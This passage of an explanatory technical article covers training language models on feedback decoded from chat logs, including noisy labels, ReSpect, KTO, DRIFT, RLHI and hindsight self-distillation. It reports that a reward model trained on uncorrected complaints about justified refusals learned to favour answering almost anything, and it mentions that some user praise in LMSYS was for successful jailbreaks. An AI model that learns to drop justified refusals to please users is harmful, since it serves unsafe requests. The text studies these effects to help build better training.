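| 20% | 0.6 | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

A company with millions of conversations a day may be able to collect 6.25 times as much data, but a research team that pays people to play tangram games probably can't. If half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so more data doesn't help.

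Real decoders usually mislabel positive and negative messages at different rates. The decoder in the example above missed 40% of approving messages but mislabelled only 2% of the others, so it shrinks any difference in real approval to 58% of its true size (60% minus 2%). A developer who has measured these rates on a hand-checked sample can correct the total. The decoder labelled 4.9% of messages positive, and (4.9 − 2) ÷ 0.58 gives the true share of 5%. But the developer still can't tell which 19 of the 49 positive labels are wrong, and those labels still go into training.

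### Why systematic errors don't average out

This assumes that the decoder is equally accurate for reactions to every kind of answer. Suppose instead that short answers satisfy 70% of users and long answers satisfy 60%. Users who are satisfied with a short answer often ask a further question, and the decoder misclassifies 30% of them as dissatisfied but makes no other errors. Short answers then appear to satisfy 49% of users and long answers 60%, which reverses their true order.

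With 100 answers of each length, chance typically moves each percentage by about 5 points, so a cautious developer might not trust the result. With 10,000 of each, chance moves it by only about half a point, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

In *WildReward*, Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find complaints about justified refusals and correct their labels, which changed about 572 of roughly 186,000 examples. They then trained a reward model with and without this correction and tested both versions on pairs of replies. The version trained without it learned to favour answering almost anything. When refusing was right, it picked the refusal only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the version trained with the correction. When the request was harmless and helping was right, it picked the helpful reply 97.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for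 the corrected version.

The 572 labels were about 0.3% of the data. If errors at that rate had been random, about 1% more data would have made up for them, by the formula above. They did so much damage because they all concerned the same behaviour and were wrong in the same direction. Such errors barely change overall accuracy, so a developer needs to check accuracy separately for refusals and other sensitive kinds of reply.

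### How often people disagree

Human labels, including those used in RLHF, also contain errors. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time when comparing replies. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each contractor independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two contractors agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². This equals 73% when e is about 16%. At that error rate, training would need about 2.2 times as much data as with perfect labels.

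Studies of feedback in chat logs usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Two researchers on Liu's team labelled the same set of about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or not feedback, and 0.60 for the exact type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report 0.65 for whether a message contained feedback.

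If both of Liu's annotators found feedback in about two thirds of messages, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed about 87% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.46 if chance agreement was 50%. People therefore seem to agree more about whether a message contains feedback than about which of two replies is better. The comparison is rough, since Liu's annotators were researchers working on their own project and the contractors had to choose between replies that may have been nearly equal. The more serious problem for retrospective training is that automatic decoders do much worse than people in open chat.

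Some more recent figures for agreement between people are lower. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues that used language models to classify ChatGPT conversations. According to the post, the human annotators who checked the classifications had a kappa of only 0.13 for the quality of an interaction, compared with 0.46 for its topic. Kappa can be low when nearly all the examples belong to one category, so the annotators may still have agreed most of the time. But the low figure suggests that judging how well a conversation went is harder than spotting a complaint.

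*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people sort 100 user messages as collaborative or directive. Their multi-rater kappa was 0.51, while an automatic classifier's agreement with their consensus ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 depending on the task. This sorting differs from judging satisfaction, but both depend on reading a user's attitude from a single message.

Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong about what the user meant. *Authors Should Annotate* (2025) argues that only the writer of a text knows what it was meant to say, and cites an experiment in which annotators tried to detect sarcasm. They scored 0.616 when measured against the writers' own intentions, on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A decoder that looks for words like "great" might give a positive label to a user who writes "Great, another bug". The 93% figure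 from the tangram game and the kappas for chat logs measure agreement between outsiders. Of the tests described here, only the one by Saito and colleagues compares decoders with what users reported.

### Wrong labels and personal taste

Some labels describe the user's reaction correctly but are still bad guides for training. The users who complained about justified refusals really were annoyed, but their annoyance wasn't evidence that the replies were bad. A more accurate decoder wouldn't fix this problem, because the reply needs to be judged as well as the reaction.

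Other complaints, like the request for a vegan pasta recipe, are reasonable but reflect one person's taste. Such differences aren't errors, and *Authors Should Annotate* notes that disagreement between annotators on subjective questions can be informative.

Treating differences in taste as random errors leads developers to collect more data, which does not resolve those differences. Among the WildChat users whose preferences Jin and colleagues summarised, those who favoured expansive replies outnumbered those who favoured concise ones by 58 to 42. If a developer assumed that everyone wanted expansive replies and that the other 42% of labels were mistakes, then by the formula above they would need about 38 times as much data. The extra data would give a more precise estimate of what most users prefer, but the model would still give expansive replies to users who want concise ones.

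To tell these problems apart, a developer can have people review a sample of the decoder's negative labels and judge whether the user was really dissatisfied, whether the complaint was fair, and whether most people making the same request would share it. If the user wasn't dissatisfied, the decoder needs fixing. If the complaint was unfair, such as an objection to a justified refusal, the developer should correct or drop the label. If the complaint was fair but personal, the developer can keep the label and store it with the user's other preferences, so that the model learns, for example, to write shorter answers for that user but not for everyone.

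## Training on positive and negative labels: the ReSpect method

After a decoder labels each reply, a developer must decide how strongly to train the model towards replies that users liked, and whether to train it away from replies they disliked. Chen and colleagues tested both choices with ReSpect. They trained six versions of the tangram-playing model in parallel, had people play with each new version, and counted the games it completed.

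### The loop, step by step

With a few example turns in its prompt, IDEFICS2-8B initially chose shapes no better than at random. A model that never succeeds gets no approval to learn from, so the team first fine-tuned IDEFICS2-8B on 90 successful turns from 25 games between pairs of people. Human listeners seldom have to undo a choice, so the team added some synthetic turns in which the speaker asks the listener to deselect a shape and the listener does.

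The 25 seed games used 101 tangrams, and every game with the model used a separate set of 912. Each round then had the same five steps:

1. Deploy the model. Players give it instructions in about 330 games, or roughly 2,400 turns. It answers each instruction with a short string such as "Deselect E select F", which counts as one action.
2. Log the context, the action, its propensity and the rest of the game.
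3. Decode the feedback. The original IDEFICS2-8B, whose weights stay fixed throughout, labels every action except the last in each game.
4. Retrain the player on the labelled turns from all rounds so far, together with the seed turns.
5. Redeploy it. The new games measure how good the retrained model is and also supply the next round's training data.

The team trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

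ReSpect needs no annotators to label its training data, but it uses some human demonstrations. Besides the 25 seed games, the team had 344 turns from another 92 games between people. In each round, they used these turns to select the checkpoint that most often chose the same action as the human listener. A developer who copied the method for a chatbot would need a similar set of trusted examples, or another way to tell when to stop training.

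### Three ways to train on a label

Filtered fine-tuning trains only on actions with positive labels. For each such action y in context x, it minimises −log π(y | x), the standard supervised loss, which raises the probability of that action. It discards actions with neutral or negative labels, such as a selection that a player answers with "no that is a bird, try again".

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, can also use the negative labels. ReSpect turns each label into a reward R, which is 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. Each action then changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to

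c × R × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction. The factor c is 1 for positive actions, and for negative actions it is the action's current probability divided by its propensity.

Suppose the deployed model selected the bird with probability 0.4, and training has since lowered this to 0.1. Then c is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and the weight on the update is 0.25 × −0.1 = −0.025. An approved action gets a weight of 1, which is 40 times as large in magnitude. If training had instead raised the bird's probability to 0.8, c would be 2 and the weight −0.2, so the correction grows as the mistake becomes more likely.

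With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, this formula would be filtered fine-tuning. ReSpect's version of REINFORCE is therefore filtered fine-tuning plus a small penalty for actions that players rejected. Both methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether the negative labels help.

KTO also uses both kinds of label. As *AAPA* (2025) summarises it, KTO does without the pairwise comparisons that DPO needs and works from a single desirable or undesirable label on each reply. Its objective borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Here the reference point comes from a frozen copy of the model. Let r be log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the current policy makes the reply than the frozen copy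 does, and let z be an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. KTO then tries to increase

- λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable reply, and
- λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one.

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply it rises, and the two λ values set how much each kind of label counts. The curve flattens at both ends, so under KTO, suppressing a reply that is already rare has less and less benefit. With ReSpect's β of 0.5, and assuming z is 0, making a bad reply ten times rarer raises σ from 0.50 to 0.76. A second tenfold reduction raises it to 0.91, and a third raises it to 0.97.

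### Why unlimited negative updates are unstable

Without the factor c, a negative update would minimize log π(y | x), which has no minimum because it goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Cutting the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the objective by 2.3, and cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 improves it by another 2.3. Training would therefore keep lowering the probability of the mistake, however small it already was.

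The same problem appears in the strength of each push. A model scores every option and converts the scores to probabilities. If we treat the whole action as one option, the slope of log π with respect to its score is 1 − π, which increases as the action becomes rarer. Multiplying by c changes how the slope depends on π. The table uses the propensity of 0.4 from the example and leaves out the −0.1, which applies equally to both columns.

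| Current probability of the rejected action | Push without the ratio | Push with the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0025 |

With the ratio, the update shrinks as the faulty response becomes less likely. Since π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, the weighted update lowers the probability itself, divided by a constant, and a probability can't go below zero.

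This matters less when a model learns only from actions it has just produced, because it hardly ever produces an action with a probability of 0.001. A model trained on a log keeps seeing the same old mistakes, however rare they have become, and ReSpect went through its log 20 times in each round. All the actions also depend on the same weights, so strongly lowering the probability of one can damage the others.

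In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues showed the damage on grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each problem, gave correct solutions a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, and trained on this fixed set. Without any ratio, the model's accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, the model mostly wrote text with no recognisable final answer.

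Le Roux and colleagues use a method similar to ReSpect's. It gives correct solutions full weight so that the model can still learn good answers to which it currently assigns a low probability. It multiplies the weight of incorrect solutions by the ratio of their current probability to their original probability, capped at 1. ReSpect's formula has no cap. If the deployed model had chosen a shape with probability 0.01 and the current model chose it with probability 0.5, the ratio would be 50 and one complaint would count as much as five approvals.

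### Results over six rounds

Each of the six versions combined one of the three training methods with either the binary or the three-way decoder. Chen and colleagues ran all six for three rounds on the same set of games, assigning players to versions at random, and then ran the best one for three more rounds. The experiment lasted four weeks, cost $11,180, and produced 7,230 games and 55,004 player messages. The table shows the percentage of games completed.

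| Training method and decoder | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, binary | 31.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three-way | 31.4 | 55.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | – | – | – |
| REINFORCE, binary | 31.4 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 | – | – | – |
| REINFORCE, three-way | 31.4 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 | – | – | – |
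| KTO, binary | 31.4 | 45.1 | 52.0 | 46.9 | – | – | – |
| KTO, three-way | 31.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 | – | – | – |

The best version went from completing 31% of its games to 82%. The players might have improved instead of the model, since people get better at describing odd shapes with practice. To check, the team brought back the initial model during the sixth round. It completed 33.0% of its games, so practice explains very little of the gain.

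Workers also later read about 1,000 turns from each round and marked what the model should have selected. The share of turns in which the model made exactly that selection rose from 31% to 53% according to the paper's main text, or from 30.7% to 52.3% in its detailed results. This gain is much smaller than the gain in completed games because a player has ten instructions to identify three to five targets, so a model can get nearly half its turns wrong and still finish if it responds to corrections. The average length of a game also fell, from 8.9 turns to 6.7.

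Each percentage in the table comes from about 330 games, so chance alone would typically move a figure near 75% by 2.4 points. The overall improvement is clear, but some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. After the third round, the best version stayed at about 77% for two rounds before reaching 81.9%. That 4.6-point rise could also be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the model had started learning again.

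The team suspected that its LoRA adapters were too limited, so it reran rounds 4 and 5 with extra adapters on the part of the model that processes images. Success improved slightly, but progress still slowed. It may also have slowed because settings chosen for a small dataset suited a larger one less well.

KTO did worst. In the second round, the version with the binary decoder began to write impossible commands such as "Deselect select select". For the third round, the team lowered the weight on desirable actions from 4 to 1, equal to the weight on undesirable actions, and blocked malformed commands. The commands were then valid, but success still fell from 52.0% to 46.9%. In that round, this version received 47 requests to start over, such as "deselect everything", compared with 7 for the best version.

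KTO's S-shaped curve should have prevented the runaway suppression described above, so suppression probably isn't the whole explanation. The team trained the other versions from scratch each round, but kept fine-tuning the KTO models from the previous round's checkpoint because this had worked better in pilot tests. Any damage from one round could carry over to the next. Chen and colleagues suspect that this repeated fine-tuning caused the trouble and think that more tuning might fix it. The experiment is better evidence against this KTO setup than against KTO in general.

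### Why learning only from approval did best

Averaged over the two decoders, filtered fine-tuning led REINFORCE by about 2 points in the first round, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. The 6-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which games were sampled, but each method had only one training run, and another might give a different result. The lead may have grown because each method learned from its own games, so a better player received more approval to learn from.

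A player's approval is more informative than an objection here. The model can switch or leave alone each of ten shapes, so there are 1,023 possible actions that change at least one shape. The model learns one action that worked when a player approves, but an objection only rules out one of the 1,023. Lowering that action's probability shifts probability to all the others, most of which are also wrong.

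The negative labels were also less reliable. About a fifth of the binary decoder's negative labels were wrong, compared with fewer than a tenth of its positive ones. The KTO results fit this explanation. KTO gave complaints more weight than ReSpect's REINFORCE did, and by the third round its game completion rate was 19 percentage points higher with the three-way decoder than with the binary one. The three-way decoder can set ambiguous messages aside, while the binary decoder is instructed to lean towards negative. Filtered fine-tuning, which never trains on the negative labels, did slightly better with the binary decoder, possibly because that decoder kept more of the approving messages.

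With reliable labels, however, training on negative examples as well as positive ones can improve accuracy. In the mathematics experiment, Le Roux and colleagues found that training only on correct solutions was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than training on both correct and incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions helped most with problems that the model had rarely or never solved. Accuracy was highest when correct solutions carried 10% to 20% of the total weight in training, and fell markedly when they carried more than half.

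ReSpect's balance was very different. Its REINFORCE versions used about five positive examples for every four negative ones, and each negative example counted for a tenth as much. By the same calculation, positive examples carried about 93% of the weight (5 ÷ 5.4), before the propensity ratio changed it. ReSpect therefore shows that adding noisy negative examples at a low weight didn't help, but it didn't test accurate ones at a high weight.

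A low weight on complaints also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Leaving the ratio aside, rewards of 1 and −0.1 are the same as rewards of 0.55 and −0.55 plus a bonus of 0.45 for every logged action. Rewarding every logged action equally amounts to imitating the model that produced the log. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes this point about a similar method from Meta, in which the extra term trains the model to imitate an older version of itself. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a reason to accept this effect: mistakes sampled from a different policy are not especially worth learning from, because the current model might never make them. Imitation is fairly harmless in ReSpect because the older model is a recent version of the same player, but imitating a much weaker model would push the model towards worse behaviour.

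The share of positive labels also matters. Players approved of a third to a half of the actions in the game, which gave the model plenty of examples to imitate. In open chat, approval is so rare that a developer who uses only positive labels discards most of the feedback.

### Limits of the experiment

The tangram game is a narrow task with a definite right answer. The players were 33 experienced crowdworkers, who had to watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before starting. They earned $0.81 per game, plus a bonus for success. A worker who stopped responding in the middle of a game lost the payment, whereas a chatbot user who gives up can simply leave.

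Chen and colleagues expect that the training brought no improvement outside the game and probably made the model's other abilities worse. That loss is acceptable in an experiment but not in a general-purpose assistant, whose developer would need to mix in other training data or limit how much each update could change the model.

Even after six rounds, the model performed well below human players. Pairs of people completed all 50 of their games, in 4.6 turns on average, and the human listener made exactly the expected selection in 79% of turns. The team attributes the gap mainly to ReSpect judging each action by the response to it. A choice can look fine at the time but cause a failure several turns later, and the method cannot trace that failure back to the choice. The model also had fewer examples of late turns to learn from.

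### Training on chat logs from other models

The best-known tests of the same idea on ordinary chat logs take a fixed log of other models' conversations, decode the feedback in it, and train a new model once. They don't deploy that model to see how users react.

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback that Mixtral had found in the LMSYS log to fine-tune three models on 8,448 replies that users had praised. The models were Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, none of which had yet been trained for conversation. A human annotator then compared 100 answers from each fine-tuned model with answers from its original version, without knowing which was which. The fine-tuned models won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the comparisons, and the results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge.

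Much of this gain came from learning to chat at all. Mistral-7B improved almost as much when the team trained it on the same number of random LMSYS conversations, praised or not. The table shows how often each version of Mistral-7B beat the original, as judged by GPT-4 and two reward models.

| Training data for Mistral-7B | Eurus-RM-7b | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 64% | 68% | 75% |
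| Replies that users praised | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised replies, then KTO with complaints added | 74% | 75% | 79% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Measured from that baseline, training on random replies produced 70% to 90% of the gain from training on praised replies, and choosing replies by feedback added the remaining 3 to 6 percentage points. LMSYS contains replies from 25 models, many of them stronger than the models being trained, so the trained models were partly learning to imitate stronger ones.

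Training on complaints added another 1 to 4 points, unlike in ReSpect. Complaints outnumbered praised replies by about 15 to 1, so the team kept only those in which the user pointed out an error, then sampled from them to balance the two groups. That filter may have removed the most doubtful negative labels. But the KTO model started from the fine-tuned one and so received more training, and the table doesn't show whether the gain came from the complaints or the extra training.

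Liu and colleagues repeated the KTO step in 2025 with two logs, two models and two tests. They used Mistral-7B again and added Vicuna-7B, which had already been trained to chat. The tests were MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-turn questions, and 500 requests from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both tests, and a weak model can score below zero on WildBench.

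| Model and test | Before training | KTO on LMSYS | KTO on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.01 | −18.81 | 11.72 |
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.33 | 24.29 |

Mistral improved on both tests, and far more with WildChat, where all the replies came from ChatGPT. Vicuna gained almost nothing on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. This suggests that the models learned mainly from the quality of the logged replies and less from the feedback on them. Mistral couldn't yet hold a conversation, so it could learn a lot from either log. Vicuna-7B had little to learn from LMSYS, where a larger Vicuna had written the replies in just over half the conversations.

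The paper gives no spread over repeated runs for KTO. In its other experiments, Vicuna's WildBench scores had spreads between 1.2 and 3.4 points, so the 4.7-point fall with LMSYS is probably real, but the 1.7-point fall with WildChat may not be.

Noisy labels are another likely cause, because the decoder often mislabelled messages in whole conversations, and some of the praise in LMSYS was for successful jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on new replies written by a stronger model did far better in most of the same tests, which again suggests that the improvement comes mainly from the replies themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded in 2026 that the evaluation is part of the problem, since LLM judges often fail to prefer an answer that fixes what the user complained about.

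### Later tests with newer models

Newer models gain less from training on old logs. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on logged replies from WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations chosen because they contain feedback. They kept the replies that users disliked. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its scores also fell for following instructions, mathematics and coding, and general knowledge, and rose only for creative writing. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, so this result alone doesn't rule out that training only on the approved replies could help.

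Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested approved replies separately. They used WildFeedback's labels, which GPT-4 had assigned, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters using DPO. They compared three ways of building its pairs of preferred and rejected replies:

- SPIN, an existing method, takes a logged reply that satisfied the user as the preferred one and a new reply from the current model as the rejected one.
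- DRIFT takes a logged reply that dissatisfied the user as the rejected one. For the preferred one, the current model writes a new reply after seeing the user's complaint and an instruction to improve.
- Iterative DPO gets its preferred reply in the same way as DRIFT, but its rejected reply is also new, written by the current model without seeing the complaint.

The table shows WildBench scores after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples per round.

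| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |

Training the model to imitate approved replies had worked best in the tangram game, but it seriously hurt performance here. Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's decline to its fixed set of approved replies going stale. The Qwen models were also newer than the versions of ChatGPT that wrote those replies, so SPIN trained them to prefer an older model's replies to their own. In ReSpect, the approved actions were the model's own successes, and imitating them made those successes more frequent.

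A reply that annoyed a user in 2023 is probably still bad, whichever model wrote it, so complaints may stay useful for longer than praise. DRIFT and iterative DPO differ only in their rejected replies, and DRIFT scored 1 to 2 points higher. With all of the roughly 11,000 complaints, the gap widened to between 5 and 7 points, because DRIFT kept its gains and iterative DPO fell below its starting point.

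DRIFT's lead may come partly from using only ChatGPT's replies as the rejected ones. The Qwen models could have improved simply by learning to write less like an older chatbot. A developer could test this by using logged replies that had satisfied users as the rejected replies. If scores rose just as much, users' complaints would have contributed little.

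## Training on what the user's reply says

In DRIFT, the model read the user's complaint before writing the preferred reply, so training used more of the complaint than a positive or negative label can hold. For example, when the user who got "YES, water is wet." complains, "I said YES or NO only," a feedback decoder records only a negative label, which leaves out the format the user wanted.

Filtered fine-tuning discards replies with negative labels, so the model learns nothing from the exchange. REINFORCE and KTO train on these replies, but they lower the probability of the whole reply, including "YES" as well as the words after it. The label also doesn't indicate what should replace the reply, so switching to "NO" would satisfy it just as well as switching to "YES" alone.

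The complaint contains the missing information, and current models can often act on it. Researchers have used this ability for training in two main ways. The model can write a better reply, which becomes the preferred reply in a training pair. Or it can rescore its old reply with the complaint in context, which shows which tokens it would now avoid.

### Rewriting the reply

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They took the follow-ups that GPT-4o had classed as re-attempts with feedback and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use each one to revise its earlier reply. They instructed the model not to make the revision much longer than the original unless the user wanted more, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. The revision will serve as an answer to the original request, before the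 user has complained, so an opening like "Sorry, here is the short version" would make no sense.

The model also reads the user's earlier messages and summarizes, in up to five points, how that user likes to be answered. This summary goes into the prompt during training. If a user has often asked for vegan recipes, the model can learn to suggest vegan pasta to people with that summary instead of to everyone. A summary requires some history, so the team kept only users with at least three conversations, and dropped those with more than 100 because they were often running automated prompts.

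Training uses DPO on each pair. With the user summary p added to the context x, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) ÷ π_ref(y⁻ | x, p))])

Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original reply, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in KTO, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the model. (Jin and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, which a loss to be minimised needs.)

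At the start, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

In the water example, the pair would be "YES" and "YES, water is wet." Both replies begin with the same token in the same context, so its probability cancels out when the formula subtracts one logarithm from the other. Only the choice between stopping after "YES" and continuing remains, which is what the user complained about. Longer replies seldom overlap so closely. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) object that a model asked to correct one fact may also change the organisation, detail or style, and that training then treats all these changes as ones the user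 wanted.

Sometimes users write the better version themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud ended up with after seeing its suggestions. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Another language model trimmed the code to the length of a suggestion, but the solution came from a developer who needed it to work. Most chatbot users never produce a finished version in the chat, so RLHI has to rely on the model's own attempt.

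### The filter and its effect

Those attempts are often poor, and so is some of the feedback behind them. Jin and colleagues therefore scored both replies in each pair with Athene-RM-8B, a reward model, which they also gave the user summary. They discarded a pair if the rewrite scored lower than the original or more than 1 point higher, since a large gap often comes from a vague request that can be read in several ways. They also required the original reply to score at least −1 and have a length of at least 1,878 (the paper gives no unit), because unclear requests tend to produce short replies.

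This last rule would remove the water example, since "YES, water is wet." is far too short whichever unit of length is used. As tested, RLHI therefore learned from complaints about long replies but hardly at all from complaints about short ones.

To test the trained model, the team took 100 WildChat users and held back each user's last five conversations. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as the judge, inferred what the user liked from earlier conversations and chose between the trained model's reply and ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often the trained model won and its scores on two standard tests that are not personalized.

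| Model | Wins against ChatGPT's replies | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites made with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Rewrites made without feedback account for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on the user-based test and nearly all of the gain on the standard tests, so the feedback seems to help mainly with what particular users want. The remaining 5.7 points may not all come from the feedback. The model that wrote the rewrites without feedback didn't see the earlier reply either, and having a draft to improve could help by itself.

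The filter, in which a reward model chooses the pairs, had a larger effect than the feedback. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering and only 2.5 without it. Their main results imply a smaller gain with filtering: 19.5 points, or 22.4 if the trained model also sees the user summary when it answers. Whichever figure is used, most of the improvement disappears without the filter.

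People agreed with the judge that training had helped. Ten participants each compared 50 pairs of replies, and they preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

### Ranking new replies for a known user

Many requests get no useful follow-up, so RLHI has a second version that doesn't need one. This version is the "online DPO" described earlier. It generates new replies in batches of 64, scores them with Athene-RM-8B, which is also given the user summary, and trains on the best and worst of each batch.

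This version won 51.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT's replies, about the same as the version that uses rewrites. Its AlpacaEval score was far higher, at 77.9%, but the same training with a reward model that never saw the user summary reached 77.0%, so almost all of that gain came from the reward model. The summary improved personalisation more, raising the win rate on that measure from 52.7% to 61.0%.

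Jin and colleagues also report that rewriting improves reasoning, with average accuracy on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. For this test, the team took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a set of mathematics problems in which people had marked each solution step as right or wrong. A simulated user then replied to each solution with something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The simulated user always finds the first wrong step, which most people asking a chatbot for help with mathematics couldn't do. The team compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the result doesn't show how much a rewrite without the simulated user's hint would have helped.

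### Comparing the model with itself in hindsight

Hindsight self-distillation does without a rewrite. Kleine Buening and colleagues run the model over the old reply twice and record the probability it gives to each token. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer. The probabilities from the second run form the hindsight policy. For the i-th token of the reply, yᵢ, the learning signal is the difference between the two logarithms:

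Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)

Here o is the user's next message and y₍<i₎ stands for the tokens before the i-th.

In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a formal, professional version of the model's draft email. Suppose the model gave the word "Hey" a probability of 0.30 when writing the draft, but gives it 0.06 with this request in its context. The signal is log 0.06 − log 0.30 = log 0.2, or −1.61, so training makes "Hey" less likely. A token that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 gets +0.41, and one that stays the same gets 0. In the real example, "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" all had strongly negative signals.

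Each token has its own value of this kind, which replaces the single reward that ReSpect's version of REINFORCE uses for a whole reply.

The same idea can also take the form of a loss:

L = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, y₍<i₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍<i₎))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible next tokens, and is 0 only if p and q are identical. If we treat every token other than "Hey" as a single alternative, the model's probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70, and the hindsight policy's are 0.06 and 0.94. The divergence is 0.30 × log 5 + 0.70 × log(0.70 ÷ 0.94), or about 0.28.

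Minimising this loss pulls the model towards what it would have written had it known the user's reaction. The bar over the second π means each update treats the hindsight policy as a fixed target. But both policies share the same weights, so the target changes between updates.

When the model has sampled the reply itself, the two forms give the same update on average, and the team used the token-by-token form because it is simpler. The update is biased for logged ChatGPT replies, because the model being trained wouldn't have written them.

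This method needs no feedback decoder, so it doesn't force each message into a category. If the user's next message has nothing to do with the reply, it should hardly change the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and the signal should be close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with heat maps of 24 conversations. In one, a user who had asked for an email next wrote "What is 27*4?", and every token in the email scored near zero. In some other conversations where the next message was unrelated, tokens that the model had been unsure about got slightly positive values, as if the change of subject were mild approval. This small set of illustrations can't establish an error rate.

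### What the proof assumes

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a proof that the method tends to maximise the user's hidden satisfaction, which they write as a reward r. They make two assumptions:

- Users choose their next message according to how rewarding it is. The probability of message o after reply y is p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) ÷ Z(x, y), where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
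- The model uses the message as a perfect statistician would. By Bayes' rule, π(y | x, o) ÷ π(y | x) then equals p(o | x, y) ÷ p(o | x).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives exp(r(x, y, o)) ÷ Z(x, y). Taking the logarithm and averaging over the messages a user might send gives r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), which is the user's reward minus a correction.

The team calls these assumptions idealised, and the second conflicts with the water example. Suppose that 30% of users who get the long reply complain that they asked for YES or NO only, against 1% of users who get a bare "YES". A complaint is then evidence that the user got the long reply. If the long reply was three times as likely as "YES" before taking the complaint into account, it would be 90 times as likely afterwards. The signal for the long reply would therefore be positive, and training would reinforce the mistake.

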